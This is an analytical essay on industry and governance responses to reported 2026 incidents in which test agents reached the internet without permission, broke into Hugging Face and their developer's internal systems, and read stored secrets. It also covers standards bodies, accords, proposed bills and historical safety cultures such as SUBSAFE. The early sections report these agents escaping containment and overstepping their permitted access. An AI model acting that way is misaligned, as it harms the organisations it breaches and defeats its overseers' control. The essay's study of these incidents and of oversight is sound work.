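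OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which is quick for a company investigating itself, but it had been much slower to notice the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts the signs OpenAI listed in its August report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public notice, agents broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that its training may have rewarded agents for such behaviour.

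The outside investigation did not cover most of this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has 91 pages of independent analysis of the attack, but only OpenAI's own account of why its staff did not act on the warnings in May and June. INPO's most useful finding at Peach Bottom was that headquarters was at fault, and an inspector limited to one week of events would have struggled to reach it.

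OpenAI's July statement mentions telling its own safety committee, a software supplier, the owners of the affected accounts and Hugging Face. It does not mention telling other AI developers, though OpenAI may have done so privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's first breach was in April. If Anthropic knew about it then and had told its rivals, OpenAI's staff might have recognised the June alert as a known danger. If Anthropic found the breach only by searching its records after July, Hugging Face's and OpenAI's candour led a competitor to look for the same fault, as a shared reporting scheme is meant to do. Anthropic and Meta may also have calculated that an admission would harm them less while attention was on OpenAI.

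### Staff letters, resignations and an essay

Staff of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and getting governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes its promise to give evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed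 work.

Evaluators with this kind of access could see things that no published report contains, such as how staff respond when an alarm goes off on a Saturday, as OpenAI's did on 27 June, but they might not be independent. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports his remark and the proposals of an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, so that companies could not choose their own.

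Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay appeared and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 14 September, Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, echoed him and wrote that AI could kill everyone. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions both men.

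Staff at different companies had made joint statements before. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to no specific action. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" followed in June 2024, signed by eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The signatories, six of whom withheld their names, asked developers not to punish criticism and to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously with outsiders. Early in 2026 hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

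That last letter is the best evidence that staff see themselves as part of something larger than their companies, because the signatories took a competitor's side. But a profession needs more than sympathy between its members. An engineer or doctor who conceals a danger can lose their licence, and in many places colleagues who learn of the concealment must report it. AI researchers have no licence or common code of conduct, and when one of them resigns in protest, the others can carry on as before.

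The incidents also tested whether safety staff at different companies help one another in ordinary work. Testers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were running the same kind of evaluation, and models at all three got out into real systems. There is no public sign that a tester at one company warned a tester at another. Staff now speak across company lines about how fast the industry should go, but they still seem to decide how to handle an alert with only their own company's experience to draw on.

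### A standards authority and three sets of promises

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before Amodei wrote. In July Hassabis had called for the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He thought it could be a partnership with government or a self-regulator like FINRA, the American brokers' body. Industry would pay most of the cost, so that it could afford leading specialists and the computing power for large tests. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and, according to The National, intends to spend more time on policy.

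The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order that would have provided it stalled. Officials then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. They responded by planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes as a body without government oversight. That is a large departure from its model, FINRA, which is supervised by a federal commission and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. SAFA's founders have not said what it could do to a developer that ignored it.

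*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, lists four tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided who could join SAFA, whether it should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests some models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first evaluations.

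The choice of leaders matters too. INPO's first president had commanded a nuclear submarine. The people considered for SAFA's senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. METR's founder Beth Barnes and the researcher Paul Christiano, who both have long experience of testing AI or making it safe, are candidates for scientific adviser. Some of these candidates had not yet heard from the group when the story appeared in late September.

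The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December. One news aggregator reported a formal announcement, but no better source has confirmed it.

The government's own arrangement moved faster. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia met Trump at the White House and agreed to a voluntary accord. As Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it, each company that trains frontier models promised four layers of control:

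- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others.

On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for these promises. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to have its internal team and external auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to review compliance by the same date. The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they need, which each company will write for itself. All four layers also operate within individual companies. Only the promise to meet regularly, set standards and exchange good practice connects one developer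 with another.

Governments outside the United States obtained a different set of signatures in November. A meeting that President Macron convened on the 9th produced the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which was backed by six countries and by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and other companies. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counts ten companies, whereas Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. The signatories promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when something goes wrong. A public directory would hold test results that are not sensitive. The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Mistral signed even though it had published no safety framework when the AI Safety Index assessed it that summer.

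The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December, when King Charles III received executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia at Buckingham Palace. It was his second such gathering in three months, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the ten principles. One is that developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility proportionately for foreseeable harms. Another is that there should be international agreement on red lines such as biological weapons and AI that copies itself. The companies helped write the text, but none formally signed it and it has no reporting requirement, according to *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. Freedom Bunker and The National both report that the principles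 are not meant to shape regulation.

Of the AI developers involved, only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all four of these efforts.

### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

In January 2025, Simpson and colleagues argued that voluntary schemes could help govern frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and made five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators. So even a study sympathetic to voluntary schemes left work for governments. The industry has since had its accident, and the conditions that helped INPO provide a more exact way to judge what has changed.

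**Fear of a rival's accident.** Like the utilities in 1979, AI developers have now watched an accident at another company, and politicians have responded to the whole industry. The shutdown power that Newsom's panel proposes would cover every large developer, including any whose tests went well. But the legal trouble has fallen mainly on OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it in August, and California's sued it in November to hold it responsible for its agents' actions. Customers who lose confidence in OpenAI can also move to Anthropic or Google, whereas people frightened by one reactor were probably frightened by them all. Developers have reason to fear the laws that might follow a rival's accident, but they could also gain from the accident itself, so the condition holds in part, and more weakly than it did in 1979.

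**Little to lose by helping.** Unlike the utilities, AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an agreement to slow down is worthless to a company whose rivals break it. They therefore don't meet this condition on pace, which is what Amodei most wanted the industry to coordinate. They have less to lose by sharing incident reports. OpenAI and its investigators published well over a hundred pages about the attack, and OpenAI judged that it could do so without serious harm to itself. The breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also happened in the same kind of test, so a lesson from one company should apply to the others, much as lessons did between reactors of similar design. Sharing accounts of accidents is the least risky way for these companies to begin helping one another.

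One condition is that the group be small enough for every chief executive to meet in one room. Only six companies signed the accord, far fewer than belonged to INPO, but INPO's chief executives had to attend its meetings, where they saw one another's grades. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, to the White House in September rather than its chief executive, and no Chinese developer belongs to the accord. So far, the chief executives have met mainly when a president or a king invited them, though the companies have promised to meet regularly. If the chief executives attend those meetings with something to compare, this condition would be the easiest to satisfy.

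AI comes closest to the nuclear model in having inspectors who know the work. METR and Redwood analysed the behaviour of hundreds of agents in about a month, and evaluators with an employee's access could follow a company's tests from day to day. Researchers also change employers often, as Coxon did, so some people already know several developers from the inside. But AI lacks the exchange that INPO's loans of engineers provided. An evaluator from a non-profit may learn a great deal at Anthropic, but confidentiality could prevent her from using it at OpenAI, and neither company gets one of its own people back with a better idea of how others work.

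**Findings that reach people with power.** INPO's grades reached people outside the company it had inspected, but under the accord an auditor's findings go to the board of the company that hired the auditor. The Paris call would make non-sensitive results public, which would help citizens but leave out the findings most likely to matter. Newsom's panel also wants developers to report serious incidents to the state within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. No developer is yet entitled to see another's audit results, and no insurer is known to base its premiums on them. This condition is not met, although SAFA's reporting rules could change that if they required members to report to one another as well as to SAFA.

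**No lobbying.** SAFA is harder to judge than INPO on this condition because it does not exist yet. Its founders all have their own lobbyists, and the White House wanted them to agree on standards before the government acted. Anything SAFA wrote could therefore become the draft of a law, which would give its members a motive to write rules they already meet. The oil industry's standards weakened in this way. 李 also quotes someone familiar with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to answer public concern. Whether SAFA will meet this condition is undecided, and its founders could settle the question by writing a ban on lobbying into its charter.

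**A regulator that can stop the work.** No American agency has a general power, written into law, to block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal bills that would create one:

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
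| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present approach to model releases, so officials already have some informal influence over them. The European Commission can fine developers and ask them to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot order a company to stop a test in California.

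The condition therefore fails in the United States, where most frontier developers work, and this weakens the other conditions. An American developer that ignored its embedded evaluators in December 2026 would risk a public dispute, a lawsuit or a call from the White House, but no regulator could order it to stop based on the evaluators' findings alone.

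## What does a chosen history do for a common identity?

A group's chosen history is defined by the parts of its past that it tells and the parts it leaves out. The incidents of 2026 gave AI developers a shared past, but its effect on them will depend on how they tell it. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities could have blamed one badly run company, but they chose to treat the accident as something that could have happened to any of them.

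### How organisations use the past

*The Invention of Tradition* (1983), a collection of essays edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, showed how much of a group's past can be recently invented. Hobsbawm used the term "invented tradition" for practices, usually rituals or symbols, that teach values by repetition and suggest a largely fictitious link with the past. In the best-known essay, Hugh Trevor-Roper argued that Scotland's Highland dress was mostly created in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He credited the modern kilt to an English ironmaster, though Scots still felt Scottish wearing it.

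Companies also use history to persuade. Suddaby, Foster and Quinn Trank (2010) argued in *Rhetorical history as a source of competitive advantage* that a firm can shape its history to persuade people inside and outside it, a practice they called rhetorical history, and that rivals find this skill hard to copy. Suddaby, Israelsen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rhetorical History as Institutional Work* that a firm's story has to fit what listeners already believe, but that listeners judge it more by whether it is plausible than by whether it is accurate. They add that invention is easiest to see in a young nation, before people take its story for granted. The AI industry is at about that stage.

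An organisation that tells false stories about accidents risks more than a watchmaker with a false founding legend, because its staff may act on the wrong cause.

### What a French engine maker left out

*Collective Memory Meets Organizational Identity* (Anteby and Molnár, 2012) examines how Snecma, France's largest maker of aircraft engines, kept the same identity for nearly fifty years. General de Gaulle's government created the company in 1945. Its main predecessor had worked too closely with the German occupiers, so the new company had to prove its patriotism. Its staff came to believe that they kept France technologically independent.

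Snecma in fact depended on foreigners twice. After the war the French government hired 120 German and Austrian engineers, led by Herman Oestrich, a former BMW engineer. They developed the ATAR, the jet engine that made Snecma a crucial supplier to the air force. From about 1970 Snecma built a highly successful airliner engine, the CFM56, with the American company General Electric, which supplied the most complex part.

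Anteby and Molnár read 309 of the 347 staff bulletins that Snecma published between 1953 and 1999, 5,622 pages in all, and measured how much space each subject received. Fewer than five pages mentioned the Germans. Engines developed with General Electric filled 292 pages, but only 18 discussed the collaboration itself. A typical article about orders for the CFM56 mentioned the American partner in a footnote.

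When the bulletins did discuss foreigners, they usually added a patriotic detail. Oestrich's obituary ended by noting that he had become a French citizen, and more than half of the 18 pages on General Electric gave a patriotic reason for the partnership, such as a request from the French government. Anteby and Molnár call the silence "structural omission" and the patriotic additions "preemptive neutralization". They argue that both protected an identity that the facts contradicted.

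More than a dozen editors produced the bulletins, with management's approval, so the pattern didn't come from one person. Employees knew about the Germans but had learned what it was polite to say. At a retirement party in the early 1980s, a manager praised a French engineer for having started as a "mere draftsman", although both men knew he had graduated from a German aeronautics school during the war. The study can't show that Snecma's common identity would have faded if the bulletins had been franker, because there is no version of the company with franker bulletins to compare it with.

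Nothing suggests that these silences made Snecma's engines less safe. But in a company that prides itself on caution, the awkward facts are its own near misses, and staff would learn from the same good manners not to mention them.

### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people on board. It had just spent nine months in a naval shipyard. A tribute from the time, on a U.S. Navy history site, calls the loss a "sad but gallant extension of the tradition of duty" and likens the dead to men killed in combat. If the Navy had seen the loss only in this way, it would have honoured the dead but found nothing to repair.

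A court of inquiry thought flooding in the engine room was the "most probable" cause of the sinking, according to a summary that the Navy released that June and the Naval Submarine League quotes. Before the submarine sailed, the shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound, found about 14 per cent of them substandard and left the rest untested. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* recounts that investigators also found the Navy had built its nuclear submarines with much stricter tolerances for the reactor than for everything else.

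The Navy responded with a programme called SUBSAFE, which has a narrow purpose. It is meant to keep water out of the hull and to make sure that a crew can bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. It does not deal with reactors, missiles or people falling off ladders. National Academies' *Implementing Change in Offshore Safety Culture*, which examined SUBSAFE as an example for the oil industry, describes its main rules:

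- The Navy may not operate a submarine without a SUBSAFE certificate, and the certificate depends on recorded facts about materials, work and tests. An engineer's opinion that a weld is sound does not count.
- The manager of a submarine design, the engineers with technical authority and the officials who check compliance must all agree before a design goes ahead.
- About 80 per cent of each audit team comes from other shipyards and contractors that face the same audits. Headquarters is audited too.
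- The Navy reviews the whole programme every ten years.

The programme retells the story of the sinking alongside these rules. Every year, on the anniversary, people from across the programme meet to discuss what they have learned and changed. They watch a film with pictures of the crew and the civilians who died, and relatives speak about their loss. Officers also tell the story to outsiders. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan began with the *Thresher* when he explained SUBSAFE to a congressional committee, and Eccles (2014), in *A Culture of Safety*, did the same for the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons plants.

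The audience at the yearly meeting matters as much as the film. SUBSAFE covers private companies as well as the Navy's own yards, so a welder at one contractor and an auditor from another, who may inspect the welder's work the next month, both hear that the same 129 deaths concern them.

### What the story does and what the rules do

NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the SUBSAFE programme, counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963. The Navy has lost only one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

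The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period includes primitive boats and two world wars. Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, the *Cochino*, the *Stickleback* and the *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026. But the *Cochino* sank after a fire and the *Stickleback* after a collision, and submarines have also improved for reasons unrelated to SUBSAFE. It is impossible to calculate how much the programme contributed, although more than sixty years without losing a certified boat is hard to attribute to luck. In 2005 a certified submarine, the *San Francisco*, hit an undersea mountain at high speed. Its charts were faulty, which SUBSAFE could not have corrected. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew reached the surface.

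A rule can stop a submarine with an undocumented weld from diving even if the inspector has never heard of the *Thresher*. The story gives the inspector a reason to insist, and gives a manager who is behind schedule a reason to accept the delay. The loss of the *Scorpion* suggests that the story is not enough by itself. Its crew went to sea only five years after the *Thresher* sank, when every submariner knew what had happened, but their boat had not been through the new certification. Certification might not have saved it, since nobody knows why it sank.

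NASA is the clearer case. Its staff could hardly have forgotten the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart on live television in 1986, yet the arrangements that should have prevented another accident still decayed. The investigation of the 2003 *Columbia* disaster found that the shuttle's managers had gradually gained power over the supposedly independent safety organisation, and that their staff had even come to chair its committees.

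The effect of rules without a story is harder to judge, because the Navy has never kept one without the other. Reason thought that accidents can produce dramatic conversions to the "safety faith" but that these seldom last, and he trusted in daily practice instead. Sullivan, too, has described a cycle of tragedy, reform, complacency and another tragedy, according to NAVSEA. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Virginia public broadcaster WHRO (2023) that one of SUBSAFE's biggest problems is its own success. Most people in the programme have never experienced the kind of accident it prevents. If she is right, safety depends mostly on the rules in the early years, and the story matters more as the accident recedes.

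The story may be wrong about the cause. Bryant (2018), a retired submarine captain, argued that underwater sound recordings do not fit the official account of major flooding from a burst pipe. A rival explanation is that an electrical failure shut down the reactor first and left the submarine without the power to climb. The Navy kept most of the evidence secret until a lawsuit forced it to start releasing the files in 2020. After reviewing 1,700 pages of testimony and more than 100 exhibits, the volunteers who sued still concluded in a U.S. Naval Institute article that SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss. The programme probably survived the doubt about the cause because it had dealt with several weaknesses at once, including the system for surfacing in an emergency.

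### The iron ring

Canadian engineers have a story that is partly false but still works. Many of them wear a plain metal ring on the little finger of their writing hand. They receive it at a private ceremony, the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer, where they promise not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass. Rudyard Kipling wrote the text in 1922, in deliberately old-fashioned language, at the request of a Toronto professor. The ritual is therefore an invented tradition in almost exactly Hobsbawm's sense.

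Many engineers wrongly believe that the first rings were made from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. A royal commission blamed the collapse on errors of judgement by two engineers, the designer and the consultant who approved his plans. The legend makes the ring that engineers wear on their drawing hand a physical reminder of that finding, whichever company employs them.

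An engineer who learns the truth about the metal loses a good story, but what she knows about bridges is still correct. A mistaken belief about why the bridge collapsed would be worse, because Canadian engineers who blamed bad steel might test the steel without checking the calculations.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the Iron Ring makes Canadian engineers more careful. Provincial licensing bodies can take away an engineer's right to practise, so Canada doesn't rely on the ring.

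### Asilomar

AI researchers have borrowed several histories, and the most hopeful comes from biology. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume the work with stronger containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, issued guidelines the following year.

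The people who retell this story are mostly researchers who want the field to restrain itself. The main association of AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009 to discuss the long-term future of AI. The Future of Life Institute held another meeting there in 2017, which produced 23 principles. Under one of them, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman both signed the principles. The story's lesson is that scientists should stop before anyone is hurt and agree on limits with their competitors.

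Histories that present the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model for AI developers usually leave out funding and commercial incentives. A university that ignored the NIH guidelines could lose its grants, whereas no comparable body enforced the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles. The biologists were competing for discoveries and prizes, and at that stage hardly any of them had a product to sell. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Asilomar therefore shows that researchers can pause when most of them depend on the same funder, but it provides little evidence about companies with investors.

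### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project appeals to people who want opposite things. Altman told a New York Times reporter in 2019 that OpenAI aspired to its level of ambition. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to build AI as capable as humans. In this version of the history, members of the group should work fast, keep their secrets and win. Other people remember physicists such as Leó Szilárd, who foresaw the danger and tried to limit it, and conclude that scientists should speak up early.

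Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics often reject the comparison because AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that researchers seldom need the two technologies to be alike. They borrow ideas about rivalry and deterrence, look for policies that failed, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that people in power have considered similarly ambitious measures before. Her defence is persuasive for careful research, but her method favours it because she included only works that made recommendations for AI.

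The works she reviews also cover events that the race version leaves out. Soviet spies infiltrated the project, so Toby Ord, whom she cites, doubts that a leading laboratory could count on a quiet period to make a powerful AI safe before rivals caught up. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to another study in the review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a scheme to preserve American dominance. Smaller or Chinese AI developers could see a safety standard written by today's leading developers in the same way.

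The race version also omits what happened when the reason for racing disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to choose a different past. They write about Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger*, where people knew of the hazard and their organisations failed to act. The lessons are unglamorous, such as passing on bad news and keeping records of who is responsible for what. They complain that much AI safety research treats the technology as so new that safety has to be reinvented, and so ignores decades of work on accidents. But they also leave something out when they dismiss talk of risk from hypothetical future AI, because industrial accidents offer few precedents for a machine that looks for its own way out of a test.

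### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

The developers agree least about their own history. In December 2020, OpenAI announced in a friendly notice that Dario Amodei was leaving and that he and a few colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since told interviewers that the group wanted to build large models with people they trusted to take safety seriously, and saw no use in arguing endlessly with someone else's vision. He denies that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason they left. Two 2025 books by journalists, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also describe distrust and personal conflict among OpenAI's leaders.

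In OpenAI's version, which omits the dispute about safety, the leavers were people with different tastes and staff should get on with the work. Anthropic's version teaches staff that safety is worth leaving a job for. It omits the quarrels, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the founders' new company became one of the fastest competitors in the race that worried them. A company that honours leaving in its own history also can't easily control how its staff apply the lesson. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, he treated the company much as its founders had treated OpenAI.

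Suddaby (2026), in *Rhetorical history*, notes that people use history to create a sense of similarity or difference, and of morality or immorality. Anthropic's founding story creates difference, and it depends on portraying OpenAI as careless. The story may strengthen Anthropic's own culture, but OpenAI's engineers can't be expected to join a common identity that treats them as an example of what to avoid.

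The same people share a history that would suit a common identity better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, set out practical research questions about accidents in AI systems. Amodei, then at Google, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, both co-wrote it. All three companies could claim the paper without blaming anyone, but this would also spare them scrutiny of their own conduct, because the paper describes accidents that other people might have.

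### Whose failure, and who checked it

A selected history is most useful for safety when independent investigators have checked it, so that people don't fix the wrong thing, and when it includes the tellers' own failures. Including those failures keeps people from assuming that accidents happen only to others, as staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did.

The *Thresher* story does well on the second count, since the Navy tells its people every year that its own work was at fault. It does less well on the first, because naval officers ran the inquiry and outsiders could not test its conclusions for decades. The Canadian engineers' story rests on a public inquiry that blamed two engineers, and its only fictional part is the claim that their iron rings were made from the collapsed bridge. The histories that AI developers tell don't admit the developers' own faults. Asilomar and the Manhattan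 Project are other people's stories, and Anthropic's is about a competitor.

The break-in at Hugging Face could become a better shared history, because outsiders have investigated part of it and other developers have admitted similar breaches. Each company would have to describe its own breach to the others' staff, with an investigator present who could correct the account. Following the Navy's example, the developers could pair this with a rule, such as a ban on starting any hacking test until somebody outside the team has recorded proof that the agents can't get out.

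Lawyers will object, since any admission could end up in court. Aviation partly avoids this problem because American law bars lawyers from using the national accident investigators' reports as evidence in suits for damages. The investigators can therefore state what went wrong without deciding who pays.

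## Whose values become the common ones?

If AI developers write a joint account of the Hugging Face break-in, or joint rules to prevent another, the largest companies will probably do most of the writing. Their values may then become the group's dominant values, meaning those that prevail because its most powerful or numerous members hold them. American nuclear utilities took many of their values from the navy, which did not compete with them for customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set standards for frontier AI, but they compete with most of the companies that would have to meet those standards.

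### Taking one's own group as the standard

A powerful group can impose its values without meaning to. The psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed the ingroup projection model in 1999 to explain this. In their model, when two groups belong to one larger group, people judge both by how well they fit a typical member. But people base their idea of that typical member partly on their own group, so the other group seems to fall short. In a review of research on the model, Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus argue that a group gains status when people consider it typical of a larger group they value.

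Suppose the engineers at one AI developer test every model for weeks and think any responsible developer would. A rival that releases quickly and repairs faults within hours will look careless to them, though it may only be careful in a different way. The rival's engineers can make the same mistake about them. This is awkward for anyone who wants competing companies to share an identity, because counting both as responsible developers gives each a standard by which to find fault with the other.

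Waldzus, Mummendey and Wenzel (2005) tested the model on Germans' ideas of Europe by having 213 participants compare Germans with either Italians or the British. People tend to stress whatever distinguishes their group from the comparison group, so participants described the typical German differently in the two versions. Their descriptions of the typical European differed in the same way, although nothing about Europe had changed. Participants who thought Germans more typical of Europe than the other nation also tended to have more negative attitudes towards that nation, though it is unclear which caused which. Waldzus and colleagues found less projection when they prompted people to think of Europe as complex.

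One remedy may be to encourage people to see the larger group as diverse. According to EASP's *The Legacy of European Social Psychology*, the more diverse people believe the larger group to be, the better they think of the other groups in it. This may also help groups with less power. In a later experiment with 76 people in two artificial groups of unequal status, members of the lower-status group saw themselves as less typical of the larger group, and a complex picture of it reduced that gap. Smaller AI developers may likewise come to see the largest companies as the real AI industry and themselves as exceptions.

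However, reminders of diversity can backfire. In one study, White Americans who identified strongly with their group reported more prejudice after researchers prompted them to think about multiculturalism. No one appears to have tested ingroup projection among rival companies. A company may lose customers if people see a competitor as the model of a safe developer, a commercial risk that Germans don't face if Italians come to be seen as typical Europeans.

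### One community's idea of safety

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced much of the AI safety field to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. They also found roots in longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future, and in the study of threats to human survival. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthened each other, and recruits then moved into companies, universities and policy organisations.

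Funding came through the same networks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's best-known donor and later convicted of fraud, led the next. METR, which proposed the idea behind frontier safety frameworks, grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI.

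This evidence shows where many of the ideas came from and who paid for early work, but it is weaker evidence that the whole industry shares the community's values. Ahmed and colleagues studied the places where the community meets, so they were bound to find its members there. Governments with no interest in effective altruism also worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that alone could explain why Microsoft included both in its framework.

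Cohere shows how projection might work in practice. Its framework lacks five of the nine elements that METR found recurring in developers' policies, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who defines a good framework by those nine elements will see Cohere as a laggard, but its framework mainly addresses insecure code and other present harms. The criticism is still partly fair, since a company worried about insecure code could also say when it would halt a release, and Cohere doesn't.

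### Present harms, labour and power

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, published a 2023 editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?" They noted that large companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the most important questions, and that researchers should study AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them.

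The critics' list of omissions has since grown. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) names lost jobs, bias, discrimination and the local effects of data centres. The working conditions of people who help make the models could be added. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. A developer could mistreat such workers and still comply with every threshold in its safety framework.

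Other critics care most about who holds power. Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, argues in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* (2026) that public institutions have already failed if private companies are the ones insisting on basic ethical limits. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, warned in Fortune (2026) that if a few companies control the main models, one corporate decision or political dispute could cut off whole countries. He wants nations to have several suppliers and to keep their own values, languages and laws. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the danger is real. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight.

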